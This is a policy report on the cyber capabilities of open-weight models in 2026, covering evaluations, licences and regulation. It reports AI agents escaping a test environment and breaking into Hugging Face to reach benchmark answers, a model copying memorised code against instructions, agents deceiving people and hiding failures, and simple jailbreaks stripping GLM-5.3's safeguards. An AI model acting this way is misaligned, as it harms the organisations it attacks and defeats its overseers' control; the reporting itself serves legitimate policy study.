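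The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and copying out data, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have ended around step 15 on average. The two most reliable American models finished in six and seven runs out of ten.

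Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate really is 10%, seven independent attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success, so an unreliable agent could still be useful to an attacker if failures had few consequences. In this test they had none, because the network had no defenders and no penalty for tripping alarms. Its designers had also deliberately built in an attack route. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

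The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3 might therefore have been more useful to someone with bad intentions than a stronger model that refused to help, and the scores don't capture that.

### How many months open models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, measures how many months pass between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

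AISI is less confident in the network result because the test used only a few networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing in a long task. This matters for release decisions because ordinary agent training could fix a problem with long tasks, as OpenAI's researchers suspected it could for gpt-oss.

In a separate test, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, but that its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By that measure, the open model was four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

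Open models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was worse at hacking, but it could be run about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

A lag in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability, which depends on how fast the frontier is moving. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warned that it couldn't use its estimate to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. GLM-5.3 provided some evidence on this question a few weeks later.

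### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights, so that it could finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Wagner saw it as a sign that Chinese labs were managing the risks of open weights more carefully. (Concordia AI wrote the risk framework for open-weight models jointly with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral observer.)

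In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the model's hacking skill "emergent" and writes that it "developed faster than we expected". But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the surprise was that the model's ability to exploit flaws grew even faster than its ability to find them.

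GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to further training. Z.ai gave the model longer and more varied tasks, such as finding out why a machine learning pipeline had slowed down, fixing it and proving that the fix worked. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had agents build them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the attempts. Z.ai counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

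This training raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%. OpenAI's extra security training had barely changed gpt-oss's score in 2025, but Z.ai started from a stronger model and trained it on a far larger scale. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another developer with similar environments and enough chips could have attempted the same training. Evaluators running a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have had to predict that its hacking score could more than double within two months.

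The three releases also show how quickly the open baseline can rise. On ExploitBench, the best open-weight model scored 24% in mid-June, 32% in late July and 54% in late August. Moonshot could describe K3 as a modest step beyond what people could already download. GLM-5.3 was too large a jump for Z.ai to make that claim, and Z.ai treated the jump as a reason to delay.

Z.ai also said it trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. The model card gives detailed notes on how Z.ai ran its capability tests but no results from the two weeks of safety tests. Outsiders can't tell what the safety tests found, or whether any result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

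### What a delay and a licence can achieve

During a delay, a lab can repair its safeguards or cancel the release, and defenders can use the model before everyone else. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access, offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and reported that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel. Two weeks is very little time to repair that many, and even when developers write a fix quickly, users still have to install it. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had a head start of more than four months when GLM-5.3's weights were released.

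A delay can't make safeguards last, because anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's refusals. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3, but said it would reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. That restriction could work on Z.ai's own service, but did not work for the published model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, tested the official release on 13 attack scenarios and that the model refused none of them.

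Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on August 25, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The licence lets people use, change and resell the model with almost no conditions. But a company that sells access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates together have more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies that only build the model into a product for end users are exempt.

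This clause applies to a handful of very large cloud companies, which already have security teams and are unlikely to attack anyone. A review could still help if Z.ai used it to check that these companies monitor their customers for misuse. But smaller hosts don't need a review, and neither does anyone who uses GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that Z.ai released under the standard MIT licence. By September 2, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times.

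Moonshot's clause may be the more useful template for safety, although it looks like a commercial measure. Its $20 million threshold covers nearly every company that hosts K3 for others, and K3 is so large that most people depend on those companies. If Moonshot required hosts to screen requests and investigate abuse, it would recover some of the control it gave up by releasing the weights. Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on release day. A licence condition would be much easier to enforce against seven known companies than against an anonymous attacker, but it would have no effect on well-funded groups with their own hardware.

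### How GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos

In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far. The US estimated that the model was around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Anthropic's researchers reached a similar result in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete, working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference is too small to show that either model is better.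 On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Kimi K3 did not succeed at any, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

Anthropic also had researchers work with the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another, the team used GLM-5.3-Flash, which has the more permissive licence. Given public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw, it built a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. People who delay installing updates are exposed to this kind of attack.

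GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview, an American model from April, but by August newer American models were stronger. In Z.ai's own ExploitBench results, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78%. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a different assessment.

Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests and failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM, and a hosted model has an advantage in such a comparison because some of its safeguards run outside the model. But Anthropic's main finding about GLM-5.3's ability has outside support, since CAISI and Irregular also rated it the strongest open-weight model they had tested.

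Tom's Hardware reports that the unmodified GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models, while Irregular saw no refusals. The testers may have asked in different ways. A model can refuse a plainly worded harmful question and still go along with a long technical task in a simulated network. Similarly, the search agents in the earlier reinforcement learning study kept most of their refusals but still made harmful searches.

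Irregular's work also raises doubts about what some hacking tests measure. When it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model had often memorised the original code and could spot the changes. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. That shortcut would not help against a private company's software. In further tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, even though Irregular had told it not to. Developers who want an agent that follows instructions should be as concerned about this as about the hacking scores.

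Cost may hold back some attackers. Tom's Hardware estimates that running the full model privately takes eight specialised chips, which rent for about $30 an hour in total, and that generating 100 million tokens would take 11.5 days and cost $8,422. That estimate assumes the chips produce a single stream of text, whereas a hosting company serves many customers at once. AISI's price of $46 for a run of up to 100 million tokens with GLM-5.2 is probably closer to what a hosted customer would pay, partly because agents read far more text than they write. The cost of private hardware is a barrier for an amateur who wants to avoid all monitoring, but not for a state or an established criminal group.

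### Autonomy outside hacking

The gap between open and closed models is smaller in most other agent work. The table shows results, in per cent, from Z.ai's model card. Fable 5 is the public version of the model behind Mythos 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of OpenAI's leading models that summer.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 46.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
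| Command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 81.0 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| Automation (AutomationBench) | 26.2 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| Use of many tools (Toolathlon Verified) | 59.9 | 76.5 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Tasks lasting up to several hours (Agents' Last Exam) | 23.8 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 23.8 | 28.6 |
| Exploits (ExploitBench) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 (Mythos 5) | 76.5 |

On the first five tests, K3 and GLM-5.3 are within six points of the American models and sometimes ahead of them. On exploits, GLM-5.3 trails by more than 20 points and K3 by more than 40. Outside measurements support the close results on the first five tests. FrontierSWE, which tests models on difficult software projects, ranked GLM-5.3 second to Fable 5, according to KrASIA. The research firm Artificial Analysis scored K3 and GLM-5.3 at 60 on its general index, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for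 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of this closeness may come from the choice of tests. Labs train on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, and scores near the top of a benchmark can't distinguish a good agent from a better one. All five models except GLM-5.2 score about 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Success rates also don't show the length of job an agent can finish without help, which METR estimates by the hours a skilled human would need. The Last Ones comes closest to such a measure for K3, but it is a hacking task, and one success in ten at 20 hours of expert work doesn't show how K3 would manage a research project of the same length.

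The general scores may matter more than the hacking scores for release decisions. A developer who downloads K3 or GLM-5.3 gets an agent that can do much of the software work of building other agents. Tests that cover only hacking, like those the two governments ran on K3, don't measure how much a release speeds up that work.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-known break-in by AI agents in 2026 involved closed models. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark that Z.ai also uses, when they escaped from the test environment. They then attacked Hugging Face, which might have held the answers to the test. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials and further software flaws to get into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said it all happened autonomously.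 Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, called it the first true AI safety incident.

Keeping the weights private did nothing to prevent this, because the agents were running inside the lab that made them. Nobody has reported a comparable escape by an open-weight agent. According to The Straits Times, Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions, but no evidence that any had escaped its operators' control. The lack of reported escapes may be partly luck, or OpenAI's agents may have been better hackers. A small company running a downloaded agent on a network is also less likely than OpenAI to notice an escape or report it.

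Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2 after the safeguards on American models hindered its work. This is the clearest case so far in which open weights helped a defender during a real attack. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a strong incentive to publicise the story. But the difficulty it describes is believable, because an investigator who pastes an attacker's code into a chatbot and asks how it works looks much like an attacker.

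The same lack of refusals makes GLM-5.2 useful to criminals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test with it. A lab could help defenders without publishing weights by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5. That works for large companies that have already applied, but Hugging Face needed help in the middle of an attack. It could use an open model immediately and keep its evidence on its own machines.

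### The attacks of autumn 2026

Criminals had shown interest in open models before GLM-5.3 appeared. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June, people on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. "Open-source agents" may refer to the scaffold, the model or both, so this case doesn't necessarily show what an open-weight model contributed.

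In October, so many serious software flaws came to light that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mentions flaws in the programming language PHP and the coding platform GitLab, as well as a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A rise in known flaws can be a sign that defenders are working harder, rather than that attacks have increased. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models, so the PHP emergency arose from defensive work with closed models.

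Attacks also increased. CyberScoop reported on November 24 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Nippon.com, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. On December 5, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

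The British agency comes closest to blaming open models. It said attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. It considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The timing fits GLM-5.3, whose weights came out a week before September. But GPT-6 Astra also came out in September, criminals had been improving their tools all year, and attackers could still use resold access even if no lab published weights.

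It is therefore unknown how much of the rise is due to open weights, and it will be hard to find out. No lab sees what people do with GLM-5.3 on private machines, and victims usually can't tell from the traces which model wrote the attack, so harm from open models is likely to be undercounted compared with harm from hosted ones. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, sees this privacy as an important part of the danger, because attackers can search for unknown flaws "in the shadows". Saxe also expects criminals to retrain open models to run long romance and investment scams with little supervision, which would not appear in any count of computer intrusions.

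### Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has been one of the more prominent defenders of open weights. In April, his *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argued against the alarm over Mythos, though he accepted that an open model with such hacking skills was a harder case than earlier open models. In early October, he went further and wrote that the world would probably have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos as open weights in April. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and after more than a month there was little public evidence of harm.

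By October 30, Lambert still largely stood by that claim but was less comfortable with it. Lambert expected AI to speed up existing trouble rather than cause a sudden break, but no longer thought "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to make very expensive changes to how it works. Lambert also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not collapse.

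Lambert argues that an exploit is only one part of an attack. The research institute Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get the right people to visit the page, take something of value and avoid being caught. This is partly why a large rise in the number of exploits need not cause an equal rise in damage. The argument is less reassuring for agents, which can increasingly do those other steps too. In The Last Ones, K3 had to carry out a sequence of 32 steps.

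The comparison with April is imperfect because GLM-5.3 arrived four and a half months after Mythos Preview. In that time, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and companies had received months of warnings. If Anthropic had released Mythos openly in April, those flaws would still have been in the software. The absence of a disaster after GLM-5.3 is therefore partly evidence that Anthropic's restriction was useful rather than unnecessary. How useful it was depends on how many of the flaws people had fixed by August.

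Lambert's argument is stronger on the most dramatic predictions. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anyone has been able to download a model roughly as capable as Mythos since August, and by early December the result was more attacks of familiar kinds. The attacks could still get worse, because attackers need time to build tools around a new model and may not yet have used the flaws they have found.

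Even before K3, some security specialists had stopped expecting restrictions to remain effective. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities away from malicious users. AISI concludes more narrowly from its own figures that defenders still have a few months to prepare.

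## The 2026 dispute over open weights and what the laws cover

Kimi K3 alarmed officials in Washington as well as rival labs. On July 20, 2026, four days after Moonshot announced the model, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models. According to PPC Land, one idea was an executive order that would have let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped every proposal, but their influence was waning. Much of the technology industry responded with an open letter, and Anthropic explained in a separate post why it disagreed with parts of it. The argument was almost entirely about model weights. The laws that now apply to AI developers are too, and they largely don't cover trajectories or environments.

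### The July letter

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is dated July 24. It had 25 signatories at launch, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The list passed 70 signatories within days and had reached 235 by August 2, when Willison (2026) described Microsoft as the organiser in *Open letters about AI development*.

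The signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in "shared training assets", and to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted targeted legal and commercial rules for people who use it unlawfully.

The signatories used "training assets" to mean datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, which could easily include trajectories and environments for agents. They were therefore asking the government to help pay for more of this material, and they mentioned no risk in doing so.

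The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of the weights after release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they opposed a ban because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. They added that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many more people can look for flaws and develop safeguards.

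The letter does not mention biological weapons or how easily users can remove a model's refusals. It also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This approach works well for a hosted model, which a lab can correct after the first serious incident, but the harm from an open-weight model may appear only when it is too late to withdraw the model.

### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

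Amodei's greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He thinks open weights matter little to that danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. His second worry is misuse and misalignment. He thinks open weights may add to this risk because developers can't easily apply guardrails, monitor use or withdraw a model. Still, he sees no benefit in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them.

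He proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei accepted much of the letter but rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. The signatories had been more cautious, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that defenders need comparable models. They did not write that defenders would benefit more than attackers.

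His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop, make and distribute even in the best case. In software, by contrast, a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and can sometimes write a fix the same day.

### What evidence would settle it

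Both sides oppose a ban, accept that nobody can recall published weights, and think open models help customers and competition. Both also want targeted rules on distillation, although they would probably disagree about what those rules should prohibit. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about facts.

The signatories are right that outsiders can do more work on safeguards when they have the weights. The KAIST researchers could restore an agent's refusals by strengthening a signal inside the model, which they could not have done through an API. But a safeguard helps against a malicious user only if that user can't remove it. A fair test would be to have independent teams build the best protections they can for an open model, then pay skilled attackers to remove them and record the cost. If these protections raised that cost from a few thousand dollars to several million, the signatories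 would have a strong case.

Amodei pointed to modular training as one line of research that might help. It aims to keep dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can leave out of the release. This seems more promising for biology than for hacking, since gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it lacked general agent skills, which no developer would want to leave out.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more is harder to test. For software, researchers would need to know how many flaws defenders found and fixed with open models, how long users took to install the fixes, and how many flaws attackers exploited first. Investigators rarely learn which model an attacker used, so the autumn's attacks have not settled the question. For biology, researchers should not wait for real cases. They could run controlled trials to measure how much a retrained model helps novices with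 harmless laboratory work, and exercises to measure how fast a country can produce and distribute a countermeasure.

Amodei wrote that rigorous testing before release should answer questions like these. Testing can show what a model can do, but not how quickly hospitals will update their software or factories will make a vaccine. A country that can put defences in place quickly could tolerate a model that would be too dangerous elsewhere, but open weights become available in every country at once.

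### Who gains from each position

NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent them computing power. Companies such as DoorDash, which signed the letter, save money by using cheap models. Fortune (2026) notes that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who led the campaign, had called Chinese open models "excellent". Google and OpenAI make most of their AI money from closed models, so they had less to gain. But signing committed them to very little, because the letter doesn't ask anyone to publish a frontier model.

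Anthropic's leading models are all closed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Amodei opposed a ban, though he acknowledged that it would have shielded American labs from competition.

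Mandatory testing could still favour Anthropic. A large company can afford the tests more easily than a small one, and a lab that hosts its model can often fix a failed test by adding a filter, which would be useless on published weights. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those of most start-ups and universities. This would remove much of the cost problem, but hosted models would still be easier to fix. That advantage is commercial, but it also reflects a real difference in risk, so it is not by itself a reason to reject testing.

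### Mandatory testing before release

The proposal has support beyond Anthropic. PPC Land reports that President Trump signed an order in June reviving a pre-release safety review he had abolished 17 months earlier. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted mandatory tests for the most advanced models, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company and asked governments to require the same of other frontier labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours, according to Gold (2026) in *An open letter to Dario*.

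Nothing obliged Moonshot to wait after the British and American tests of K3, so a law would have to state in advance which test results delay or stop a release. For open weights, evaluators would also need to retrain the model the way an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China too. Without that cooperation, a testing law could hold back American open models while American users kept downloading Chinese ones.

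Testing for hacking, biological and alignment risks also leaves out how much a model speeds up AI development. In a separate letter on July 28, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. OpenAI backed open weights as a company, while one of its most senior researchers asked for ways to slow automated AI development. Those positions are compatible if open models stay well behind the frontier, but in July K3 was close to it on most agent work.

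Gold, a software engineer, proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. He argues that this would slow AI development more than outside evaluators would. Such a law could make expensive training runs less profitable, because competitors could sell the same model the next day. But it would also give everyone the strongest public agents at once, with no way to withdraw them, and labs could still keep their best models for internal use.

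### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws for frontier AI developers that use nearly the same definitions. California's SB 53 (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, are large frontier developers. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring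 more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it fits agents well.

The law covers open weights, although it never mentions them. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which a public download does. A possible loophole is that sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A lab that published weights under a research licence, as Meta did with Code World Model, could therefore argue that it hadn't deployed the model.

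Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but they may then publish the same weights if they also publish the report.

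Reporting rules suit hosted models better than open ones. Once a developer discovers a critical safety incident, California gives it 15 days to report the incident and New York gives it 72 hours. A developer that can't see how people use its model may never discover one. The definition is also narrow, covering deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents caused no reported injuries and began in a test, so it might not have qualified.

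New York's version applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois adds outside audits: the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the first chamber requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law kept the audits and closely follows the other states' definitions. But the auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether its model is safe to release, so a developer with weak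 rules could pass.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union, wherever they are based. PPC Land reports that the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold for such a model at 10^23 operations. The Act therefore covers far smaller models than the American laws do. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

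Article 53 exempts open-source providers from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must also let people use, change and share the model freely. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or imposes extra conditions on users above a certain size. Code World Model and Kimi K3 would therefore probably not qualify for the exemption, and GLM-5.3 might not either. GLM-5.3-Flash probably would, because it has a standard MIT licence.

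The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The EU therefore already requires testing, although providers may run the tests themselves. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues report that, for open weights, the code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to downstream users.

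### Retraining falls below the thresholds

The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original model posed systemic risk. The new provider is responsible only for its modification.

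The American threshold is harder to reach. California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 operations, but a frontier developer must itself have used that much computing power. Read most naturally, this means a start-up doesn't become one by lightly retraining somebody else's frontier model. The law firm Latham & Watkins contrasts SB 53 with an earlier California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have covered derivatives of large models.

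The OpenThoughts-Agent project shows how far ordinary agent training falls below these lines. Its final run took about 480 chip-hours. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, close to the maximum for recent chips, the total was

480 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 operations

The training run used almost 60,000 times less compute than the American threshold and about 19 times less than the lowest European threshold for modifications, yet it nearly doubled the model's average score on agent benchmarks.

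By the same arithmetic, training gpt-oss-120b took no more than about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. OpenAI's worst-case tests were voluntary, and a lab that released a similar model today could skip them without breaking any of the state laws. The EU can classify a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk, but it would have to decide to do so.

Distillation makes the thresholds less informative still, because the American laws don't count the computing power that went into the teacher.

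### Datasets and environments

None of the three state laws places a duty on someone who publishes trajectories or environments, because they regulate people who train or deploy models. The EU's summary of training data describes what went into a model, so a company that publishes only a dataset doesn't have to write one. Article 25 of the Act exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components from having to sign agreements with the makers of high-risk AI systems that use them. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, encourages these suppliers to provide documentation such as data sheets.

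| Law | Publishing open weights | Retraining someone else's model | Publishing trajectories or environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies. Open-source models escape some paperwork, but not the systemic-risk duties above 10^25 operations | Applies if retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power | No duty to assess the risk |
| California SB 53 | Applies above 10^26 operations. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments | Applies only if the developer itself uses more than 10^26 operations | No duty |
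| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California, with an exemption for academic research at New York universities | No duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus yearly audits of large developers from 2028 | Much as in California | No duty |

Legislators had sensible reasons to start with computing power. A developer can estimate it before training begins, it has tracked capability fairly well, and a threshold based on it spares small companies. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new laws may then be needed. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, starting by January 2027. Those updates could lower the thresholds, but adding datasets would take a new law.

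Such a law would be hard to write well. Trajectories are records of work, so a broad definition could cover the logs of any company that uses an agent. A narrower rule could require only large frontier developers that publish agent data or environments at scale to run a before-and-after test on a common model. That rule would miss NVIDIA and Microsoft if they didn't count as frontier developers, so a threshold based on the size of the data release might work better than one based on the publisher's own models.

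### The House report on Chinese models

The most detailed American government document on open weights since the July letter is about dependence on China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published it on November 20 with the House's select committee on China, after a seven-month investigation. The two Republican chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace it. A model is harder to trace than equipment because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

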